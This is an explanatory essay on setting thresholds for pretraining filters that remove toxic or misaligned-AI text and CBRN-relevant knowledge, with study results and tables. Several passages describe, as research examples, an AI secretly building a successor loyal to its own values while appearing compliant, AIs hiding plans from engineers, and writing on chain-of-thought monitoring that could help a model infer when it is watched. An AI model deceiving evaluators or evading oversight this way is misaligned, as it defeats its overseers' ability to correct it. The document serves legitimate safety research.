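# Setting Pretraining Filters for Harmful Dispositions and for Hazardous Knowledge

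## What the two kinds of filter try to remove

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages. Pretraining often ends with midtraining, also called annealing, a stage that uses a smaller, higher-quality mix of data. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives and has no consistent manner. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer prefers.

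Developers delete some web documents before training starts to keep unwanted material out of a model, and they do this for two reasons. A disposition filter removes text that they think teaches a model to behave badly, such as toxic text or portrayals of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend). A knowledge filter removes text containing facts or methods useful for weapons, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. Both filters use the same machinery, but they may need different settings.

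### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the simplest form of the procedure. A scorer gives each document a number for how harmful it looks. The developer picks a threshold, deletes everything that scores above it, and trains a model from scratch on what remains. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of documents.

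The scorer can be crude. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found, among other methods, word lists that flag any sentence containing a listed term and classifiers that recognise toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of biology text, used two scorers in sequence. The first selects documents that contain at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The second, a small language model, gives each of these documents a probability of being hazardous. More than 90% of documents never reach the language model, which helps keep the computation for filtering below 1% of that needed for training.

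No scorer separates harmful from harmless text perfectly. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, 200 of them truly harmful, and a scorer rates each document from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented.

| Remove if score is above | Harmful, removed | Harmful, left in (misses) | Harmless, removed (over-removal) | Harmless, left in | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 9,795 | 50% | 95% |
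| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 60 | 9,740 | 80% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 196 | 4 | 784 | 9,016 | 98% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes 220 documents, including 160 of the 200 that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes (160 of 200), and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful (160 of 220). A miss is a harmful document that stays in the training data, and over-removal is the deletion of harmless or useful documents. The filter's operating point is its threshold together with the resulting recall and precision.

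Lowering the threshold always removes more harmful documents and more harmless ones, but the ratio changes. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 60 more harmful documents and 55 more harmless ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 36 harmful documents and 724 harmless ones, about 20 harmless documents for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful document compared with deleting a harmless one, which the table doesn't show. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold either. Because most documents are harmless, a developer who deletes nothing classifies 98% of documents correctly, compared with 92% at the strictest setting.

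Lowering the threshold also makes real filters remove more documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with their two-stage filter at two thresholds. The filter removed about 2% of the midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.5 and about 5% at 0.0105.

A filter's published precision depends on the mix of documents in the test set as well as on the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list alone, its precision was 58% on a test set built from scientific papers and 44% after they added web pages that the list had already flagged. Recall stayed at 98%. Nobody can count the truly harmful documents in a real corpus (theirs held about 410 million documents for the main pretraining stage), so every recall figure is an estimate from a labelled sample, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the sample and the labels.

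### What the model would do, and what it would know

Knowledge and dispositions are easiest to tell apart in the finished model. Knowledge is what the model can get right when asked, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise.

Researchers' tests follow this division. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and the viruses that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Experts wrote the questions to be closely related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Such material, which stands in for real weapons knowledge in experiments, is called proxy knowledge. Chen and colleagues used questions from the same benchmark. Each question has a right answer, and a model that lacks the fact can only guess or exploit clues in the wording.

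*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) measured dispositions with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned course of action. In one scenario, the model must design its own successor. It can make a successor that is faithful to the developers' specification, or one that is loyal to the model's own values but appears compliant to evaluators. The score is how often the model picks the misaligned option, not whether it can recall a fact.

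A check that Tice and colleagues ran on their questions also shows that a model can recognize misaligned conduct without being disposed to it. They gave the scenarios to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, under two sets of instructions. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Conversely, a model could be quite willing to help someone make a nerve agent but not know how. A knowledge filter tries to produce that ignorance, whether or not the model is willing to help.

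A disposition filter might remove, for example, a forum thread in which the regulars abuse a newcomer for forty posts, and a short story in which an AI hides its plans from its engineers until it controls the power grid. Neither contains facts that would help someone plan harm, but a model trained on such documents might imitate them. A model that has learned to continue abusive threads can produce abuse, and a model trained on many stories about scheming AIs may behave like the AIs in them once someone tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call the second effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

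A knowledge filter might remove a history of a state's weapons programme and a virology paper whose methods section describes how a laboratory altered a virus. Both could be sober, even admirable, in tone, but developers worry that a user could get the contents out of the model and act on them.

### Why the labels differ in kind

Whether the history is hazardous depends on its topic and level of detail. A single page on production can make it hazardous, even if the other three hundred pages cover ministers, budgets and defectors. The historian's opinion of the programme is irrelevant, because a book that condemns the programme can describe the same production method. Someone who knows the subject can therefore label the text by reading it.

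Such a filter tends to make crude errors. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of what their filter had removed from the midtraining data. It included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short and a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave. Pandemic vocabulary presumably triggered the filter. Both deletions are clearly mistakes, and a better classifier ought to avoid them.

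Hazardous knowledge is still hard to label. Much biology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both medicine and weapons, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely a filter can target the harmful part. O'Brien and colleagues set this problem aside and used the existing benchmark as their target. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the harmless text too or keep the unwanted passage. Even small fragments can matter, since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, instead of documents. People can still agree to judge text by its relevance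 and specificity, even if they disagree about where to draw the line.

A disposition has no such scale, because what a passage exemplifies depends on its stance and context. Someone who tells a forum that a slur is unacceptable may well repeat the slur. Hate speech researchers call this mentioning a word rather than using it, and automatic classifiers are bad at telling the two apart. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that classifiers more often mislabel counterspeech (replies that oppose hate or misinformation) as harmful when it contains quotation marks.

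Quotation is only part of the problem. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) describes a test on replies that opposed hate but scored as highly toxic. The researchers removed the quoted text, replaced each slur with "person", and measured toxicity again. The overall result did not change, so the toxicity seems to have come mostly from the repliers' own words. A toxicity score cannot show whether a foul-mouthed rebuke to a racist is a good or bad example for a model. Context, which a word list ignores, does help with the narrower task of telling hate from counter-hate. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), classifiers did this significantly better when they were also given the comment to which a post replied.

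Text about AI raises the same difficulty. Tice and colleagues' word list flags any document that pairs a term for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative term, such as "manipulates". The documents it flagged include a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and an article on six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. The article's author plainly opposes harmful AI, and it is far from clear that training on it would make a model behave worse.

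Tice and colleagues provide better evidence that stance matters, using documents they generated themselves. These include two textbook chapters based on the scenario about designing a successor. In one the AI builds its successor to follow the official goals, and in the other it secretly preserves its own values. The chapters share most of their vocabulary, including "deception", so a word list would very likely flag both. Yet adding documents of the first sort to the training data made models choose the misaligned option far less often, while adding documents of the second sort made them choose it somewhat more often, at least on questions about the same scenarios.

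In practice, a disposition filter often uses a document's topic as a proxy for its stance. The list from Tice and colleagues also deletes any document that names a leading AI company or contains the phrase "large language models", whatever its author thinks of them. They accepted this for an experiment and call the approach unsuitable for production use.

Toxicity filters can have a loosely defined target. Rathi and Radford class toxicity among "fuzzy characteristics", and results from Stranisci and Hardmeier support this. They ran several filters over the same sentences from web text, all of which mention people. One word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences, depending on which group the people belonged to. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed between 0.11% and 0.13%. Some of that gap must come from how strictly each filter was set, but Stranisci and Hardmeier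 also conclude that the filters differ in what they catch.

The first assumption in the table of 10,000 documents, that 200 are truly harmful, is much less certain for dispositions than for knowledge. An expert can tell whether a page contains a hazardous method, but judging whether a page will make a model more deceptive means predicting the outcome of a training run, and even the predicted direction of the effect may be wrong. A disposition filter with 98% recall therefore removes 98% of the documents its designers suspected, not necessarily 98% of the truly harmful ones.

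### Documents that fall under both heads

Some documents are candidates for both filters. A terrorist manual that celebrates an attack and explains how to repeat it is easy to recognize as one. AI safety research is harder to recognize. A paper that explains how a model could deceive its overseers portrays AI systems as potential deceivers, and Tice and colleagues list technical work on scheming AI, along with fiction, as a source of such portrayals. The paper also contains usable information. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such writing could help a model infer when someone is watching.

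Chen and colleagues suggested filtering this material in future work at the end of their August 2025 post. Their experiments covered only CBRN text. They would remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour such as scheming, sabotage or reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards), along with documents that encourage it. They suggest that models trained without these documents might be "less capable of such behaviors, and less inclined to engage in them".

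The suggestion combines two claims that need separate evidence. "Less capable" is a claim about knowledge, and it holds only if the strategies are too specific for a model to work out unaided. "Less inclined" is a claim about disposition, so the text's attitude toward the behaviour it describes matters. Safety researchers describe deception in order to prevent it, and the documents that improved behaviour in the experiments of Tice and colleagues often showed an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it. The same paper could be worth deleting for what it explains but worth keeping for the attitude it conveys. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, their word for dispositions.

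The two filters also differ in who would misuse the information they try to remove. A user could misuse a recipe for a weapon, and a model that refuses to share it offers some protection. Refusing users' requests doesn't help when the model itself might use a method for evading oversight.

How strictly to run each filter depends on three questions. The first is what a missed document does to the model and, through it, to the world. The second is how much of the damage from a miss or an over-removal a developer can correct later. The answer may be different for an open-weight model, because anyone can train its published parameters further and no one can recall them. A safeguard on such a model also needs tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training it withstands before the suppressed ability returns. The third question is whether, given the first two answers, the two filters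 should run at the same threshold or at different ones.

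## How filters for weapons-relevant knowledge are set

Developers can't calculate the best threshold for a knowledge filter because nobody can count the hazardous documents in a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold based on how much text the filter removed. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and picked one based on the results, and Rathi and Radford used a statistic that balances precision against recall. All of them tested their filters' effects on finished models, but none quantified the harm from hazardous text that a filter misses.

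### Building the blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from two collections of scientific papers assembled by the developers of the WMDP benchmark: 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. They gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then kept only the terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers, a cut-off they tuned on labelled documents. This left 6,178 terms.

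A 40% cut-off is lenient, because a term can stay on the list even if harmless biology papers use it more often than proxy papers do. A published sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "coronaviruses" and the name of a commercial DNA extraction kit. The filter flags any document that contains two listed terms, and many ordinary genetics papers must contain at least two.

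On the wider of the two test sets, the blocklist had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. It missed roughly 190 of about 10,800 proxy documents and flagged roughly 13,500 of the 19,500 harmless ones, more than two thirds. Most of these were biology papers or rewritten versions of them, which are much harder to tell from proxy knowledge than an average web page is.

The 98.2% recall figure effectively measures the blocklist's performance only on scientific papers and on versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The test set also included web pages, but the blocklist had already flagged all of them, so a hazardous page with fewer than two listed terms could not get into the set and count as a miss. The number of hazardous web pages that the blocklist misses is therefore unknown.

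Precision on ordinary web text appears to be well below 44%. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the same web pages, about 75,000 that the blocklist had flagged, and it labelled only about 8,500 of them (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample is representative and the labels are accurate, almost nine in ten web pages the blocklist flags are harmless.

### Choosing the classifier's threshold

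The blocklist flags 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A developer can delete them all or send them to the second stage, a ModernBERT-Large classifier. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including the web pages Llama had labelled. Many documents are too long for the classifier to read at once, so it scores them in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

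O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of midtraining documents. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would delete any document with a chunk that had at least about a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge. The paper gives no calculation to support the number other than the share of text it removes. They say that they tuned little, to avoid fitting the filter too closely to the benchmark, and that they preferred deleting too much to missing hazardous text. One practical reason to base a threshold on the share of text removed is that a developer can at least measure it.

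At the looser threshold of 0.5, where the classifier must consider a chunk more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents. The pretraining figure is close to what Llama's labels would predict, because 11% of the 8.42% that the blocklist flags is 0.93%. So the extra documents that the stricter threshold removes are mostly ones the classifier rates as probably harmless. Comparing the two thresholds would show whether removing them achieves anything.

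The paper doesn't make that comparison. The looser model is public, and *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a model card from EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, lists it with the rest of the suite. But O'Brien and colleagues' notes on the released models give the location of the looser model's results as "Not Included", and their published table of filter settings omits the model.

They also did not measure how accurately either filter sorted the real training corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been a very large job. They concede that the filters probably remove many documents they should keep, and the two-stage filter's deletions support this. Most of the deleted midtraining documents were research papers, as one would hope. But most of the deletions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, looked mistaken, including a programmer's question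 about making .NET software harder to reverse-engineer. Translation exercises may also have confused the classifier, which was trained only on English text.

*Deep Ignorance* infers that its filter's recall was high enough because the trained model's score on proxy knowledge fell close to chance. That is reasonable for this model, which has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. But it is weak evidence about how much a larger model would learn from the hazardous documents the filter missed.

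### What the settings did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues compared four combinations of the two filters with an unfiltered model. They tested proxy knowledge in two ways because a model can get 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right by always choosing the longest answer. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the cloze test, they computed the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together, then took the most probable one. Guessing gets 25% on both tests. The general average combines four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. All scores below are percentages.

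| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, cloze | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist only | Two stages | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Two stages | Blocklist only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

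Filtering works on this measure. All four filtered models scored about nine or ten points below the unfiltered one on proxy knowledge, and at or near chance on the cloze test.

O'Brien and colleagues interpret the differences between the filters as a trade-off, in which the blocklist alone suppresses slightly more proxy knowledge and the two-stage filter preserves slightly more general ability. One would expect this trade-off, but these results can't establish it. The four proxy averages lie within 1.1 points of each other. With 868 multiple-choice and 1,076 cloze questions, sampling error alone is around 1.5 points on each score, and each setting had only one training run. The models' ranking also changes with the choice of questions. On the full WMDP-Bio set, the model with the blocklist throughout scored lower than the one with two-stage midtraining (39.91% against 41.16%), but it scored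 higher on the harder multiple-choice subset.

The general average is no more reliable. Two-stage filtering throughout training appears to beat no filtering by 1.3 points. A real gain would be odd, and nearly all of this one comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.08% on it and the two-stage model 51.81%, but elsewhere in the paper the unfiltered model scores 51.87% on the same benchmark. Without LAMBADA, the averages of all five models fall between 58.3% and 59.2%.

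Benchmarks like these are also poor at detecting over-removal in biology, where a filter that deletes biology papers should do the most damage. The researchers classify only four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the knowledge test included in the average, as biology. A model could therefore lose a good deal of legitimate virology knowledge without the average changing much.

The more useful comparison is between the two models with the blocklist alone in pretraining, which differ only in their midtraining filter. The classifier kept almost half of the midtraining documents that the blocklist had flagged, lowering the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, and proxy knowledge did not measurably rise. Most of those documents were probably harmless, or at least taught this model nothing that the tests could detect, so removing fewer documents seems not to have reduced safety. The paper did not test lowering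 the share further, from 4.96% to 2.02%.

Two features of the experiment probably make the filters look better than they would be in practice. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from papers that include sources of the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter was aimed at the material on the test. A real developer must also worry about hazards that nobody has catalogued. The models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full benchmark, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size with much more training.

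Few filter thresholds have results because each one needs its own training run, and one run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version of it that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. They compared several classifiers on this synthetic set by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about harmful CBRN content, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

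Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the small classifier scanned the corpus instead. In one variant, Sonnet served as a second step. This combination did worse than the small classifier alone, and models trained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle idea of harm better than written rules do. Both explanations are plausible. If Sonnet wrongly cleared many documents, the filter would have little effect, but that would hardly explain a score above the unfiltered model's, so chance may be partly responsible. The classifier that did best on synthetic text was never used on its own to filter the corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have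 done.

They then trained models on data filtered by the small classifier at a range of thresholds and compared the models' harmful and harmless abilities. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), with no significant loss on any harmless test. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points).

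The advantage of this method over a fixed removal budget is that the developer sees how each threshold affects the model. But the threshold that scores best will have benefited partly from luck, and a fair estimate of its effect would need fresh questions or a second training run. The mathematics scores, which rose at some thresholds and fell at others, give some idea of the noise.

A threshold of 0.939 isn't necessarily more permissive than one of 0.0105, because the two come from different classifiers, and a score of 0.9 from one may mean the same as 0.1 from the other. The share of documents removed would be a better common measure, but Chen and colleagues don't give it. The remaining comparison is the effect on the finished models. The filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% to 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full WMDP-Bio set, while Anthropic's filter removed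 a third. This is only weak evidence that the 0.939 setting was more permissive, because the models, corpora and questions all differ.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford wanted to test many settings on models too small to have dangerous skills, so they treated medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, then measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) on medical, biological and other papers. A good filter raises the loss on medical text without changing it on the rest.

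For most experiments they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on held-out web text. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2T / (2T + M + O),

where T is the number of harmful items removed, M the number of misses and O the number of harmless items removed. In the invented corpus of 10,000 documents from the previous section, F1 is 0.66 at a threshold of 0.9, 0.76 at 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.1, so this rule would choose 0.5. M and O enter the formula in the same way, which means that a miss counts exactly as much as an over-removal. That suited Rathi and Radford, who wanted a fair comparison between methods. A developer who used the rule on weapons text would be assuming that leaving in a page on nerve agents is no worse than deleting a harmless page about pesticides.

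They also varied the threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters at each setting. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with individual tokens filtered out consistently predicted biology text better than models trained with whole documents filtered out.

The makeup of the corpus explains why. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier labelled only 18% of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical by the token-level labels. Deleting whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and leaves medical passages in many of the documents that remain.

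Token filtering comes in two forms. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, and also replaces the tokens in the input with a placeholder. Removal suppressed more knowledge but left gaps in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. It would need about a thirtieth of the computation used for the largest document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth of that used for the largest model with token removal. They describe these as compute slowdowns of about 30 times and over 7,000 times.

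The second figure, a slowdown of 7,000 times, is rough because it seems to require extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model in the series. Rathi and Radford increased data in step with parameters, which makes computation grow roughly with the square of model size. Their smallest model would therefore have used something like a thousandth of the computation of their largest.

The gap between the two methods is also smaller on tests of what the models can do. Both kinds of filtering brought the largest models close to chance on two medical exams, though token filtering lowered scores further on one of the exams. The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly cited contaminated food and the bacterium's toxin. The document-filtered model mentioned food poisoning but named the wrong organisms, and a model trained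 with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

These results are another reason not to judge a filter by its F1 on a labelled set. The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89) but made a worse filter. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had an F1 of 0.61 on their wider test set but reduced cloze scores to chance, while the Sonnet classifier, with an F1 of 0.96, made Anthropic's filter worse. The test sets differ too much for their scores to be compared. Within a single set-up, though, classifier quality matters. When Rathi and Radford fixed removal at 20% of tokens, their better token classifiers suppressed more medical knowledge for the same loss of performance elsewhere.

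### Bad labels and lower thresholds

Labels for real weapons text are likely to be worse than labels for medicine, so Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter. They took their best token classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and randomly flipped a share *r* of its decisions. This makes the error rate 1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*, so flipping one decision in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. The first few added errors damaged the filter most, and later ones did progressively less damage. But real classifiers don't fail at random. One that consistently misses a single dangerous method could score well on average and still leave that method in the corpus.

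If a classifier is poor, they propose lowering its threshold and accepting the loss of more text that should be kept. They argue that even a crude filter removes a larger share of the unwanted text than of everything else. With a strict enough threshold, it removes nearly all the unwanted text and leaves some of the rest, and a sufficiently large model can still learn what it needs from what remains.

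Low precision can be acceptable when harmful text is rare, because a filter may delete only a small part of the corpus even if most of what it removes is harmless. In the invented corpus, only 20% of the documents removed at the strictest threshold were harmful, but 92% of the harmless documents stayed in. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues is a real example. Its precision was perhaps 11% on web pages, but it left more than 90% of documents untouched.

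In the experiment, stricter thresholds moved sufficiently large models towards the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. They also worsened predictions on every kind of text. Rathi and Radford present the result as encouraging for developers who have only a bad classifier, but the classifier whose threshold they varied was their best one. A strict threshold gives a good classifier low precision, but it doesn't make it score harmful documents as clearly harmless, as a bad one does. Lowering the threshold catches documents with slightly suspicious scores, but it can't catch those scored as clearly harmless without deleting almost everything.

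Developers may not need precise labels to train a token classifier. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. When trained on a weaker model's labels, token classifiers also became more accurate than those labels, which document classifiers failed to do. But most of the labelling in these experiments relied on models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a developer filtering data for the world's most capable model would have no such model to use.

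### Whether filtering keeps up with larger models

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, in that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones of the same size. But the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, only more slowly. Whether a model can give someone enough help to build a weapon depends on what it knows, not on how much more an unfiltered model would know. A threshold that is strict enough for one generation of models may therefore be too lax for the next, even if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models keeps growing.

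Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, in which case the benefit of filtering would shrink again at large sizes. This complicates their case for strict thresholds. If large models can recover ordinary biology from the little text an aggressive filter leaves, they may also be able to recover hazardous biology from a handful of misses. As models learn more from less text, removing too much harmless text does less damage and each miss does more, and both are reasons to filter more strictly. It is still unknown how far this goes, since their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion.

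Filtering also works better when it starts early in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the midtraining data, which is much smaller and takes less compute to scan, will probably lose much of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both pretraining and midtraining data in every combination they tested, and found no clear penalty for using the more selective filter in either stage.

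### What developers disclose

Developers have published little of this detail for the models that people actually use. When O'Brien and colleagues released their study in August 2025, some developers had reported filtering their data for safety, including OpenAI in its documentation for the open-weight model gpt-oss. None had described the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect on what the model could do. Chen and colleagues' post, published the same month, gives more detail, including a comparison of classifiers, one threshold and paired results. However, it describes an experiment on models of "medium" size and does not give the share of data removed. Rathi and Radford write in their 2026 paper that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but this does not show how strictly the laboratories filter.

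Developers have a good reason to withhold the documents that a CBRN filter removes, because the collection would be useful to someone trying to build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data as a precaution. Developers could still publish the share of documents removed at each stage, an estimate of recall on real web pages, and a comparison of the filtered model's scores with an unfiltered model's, since none of these would tell anyone where to find a hazardous document.

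## How filters for toxicity and misaligned behaviour are set

Most of the evidence on disposition filters concerns toxicity, because developers have filtered for it for years. The builders of C4, a corpus of web pages from 2019, deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, so they had no threshold to set. Some later developers, including Google's LaMDA team, instead used classifiers, which need a threshold.

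Few developers disclose their filter thresholds. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted technical reports by the kind of harm filter they describe. The reports for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning describe toxicity classifiers, while those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 don't mention harm filtering. Descriptions have become vaguer over time, and Google's report on Gemini mentions only safety filtering "based on our policies". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and they leave detectors for individual harms to future work. They don't give the threshold or the share of text removed. Knowledge about thresholds therefore comes from research models.

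### What stricter toxicity thresholds cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 without its word-list filter and on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including books, code and research papers. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested, and tried five filtering thresholds. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. The last column below gives the change in average score on a large set of question-answering tests, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

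| Remove if toxicity score is above | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

A threshold of 0.95 removes very little text and does no measurable harm to the model. A threshold of 0.3 removes 39% of the corpus, and the resulting model answered questions worse in every subject area tested. It is unlikely that two in five web pages are toxic, so most of the deleted pages must have been non-toxic.

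Stricter filtering reduced toxic output but also made models worse at recognising toxicity in other people's writing, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples. The most heavily filtered models were the worst at recognising it, which matters to anyone who wants to use a language model as a content moderator.

Longpre and colleagues point out that some of the loss in question answering could come from having less text to train on. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because when they trained another model on C4 without the 8% that looked least toxic, question answering improved by 1.7%. This reverse filtering also gave the best results on every test of recognising toxicity. Most of these differences are only a percent or two, apparently between single training runs, and results for individual subjects vary by more than that, so the overall trend is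 more reliable than any one row of the table.

Some text that developers want also scores as toxic. Books have the highest Perspective toxicity scores in the Pile but are among its highest-quality text, because novels contain swearing and sex as well as carefully edited sentences. Removing books, which make up 7% of the Pile, cut toxic generation by 6.2%, but it also cut performance on toxicity recognition by 1.3% and on question answering by 2.7%. Perspective was trained on comments from online forums, where an obscenity is probably a better sign of abuse than it is in a novel.

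Most developers also run a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or other trusted text. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made models better at nearly all tasks but also more likely to produce toxic text. A developer who tightens the quality filter may therefore have to tighten the toxicity filter to keep toxic output from rising.

### Whose text the filters remove

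Some toxicity filters remove text about certain groups of people at higher rates than text about others. In a test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, which grouped people by gender and origin, C4's obscenity list removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, or from minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The relative gap between Western women and men was wider with profanity-check, a classifier that the builders of the Pile used. It removed 0.89% of sentences about Western women, about four times the rate for Western men. Perspective removed sentences about all the groups at almost the same rate.

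These figures don't show how much of the removal was a mistake. People may write more abuse about women, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more sentences about them. Either way, the filtered corpus contains fewer mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite an earlier analysis of C4, which found that filtering was associated with a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

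They conclude that filters affect women most, which holds for most of the toxicity filters they tested. But the two quality filters removed more of the sentences about Western men than about Western women, 15% against 13% for one filter and 45% against 33% for the other. Both also removed far larger shares than the toxicity filters did. A developer worried about losing text about particular groups should probably check the quality filter first.

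### When removing toxic text backfires

Longpre and colleagues found the trade-off in models with no safety training. Most people use models only after post-training, and a filter that makes the base model less toxic could still make the post-trained model harder to correct.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed the same, while the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice, then applied several methods of reducing toxicity:

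- Prompting, in which they told the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content.
- Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.
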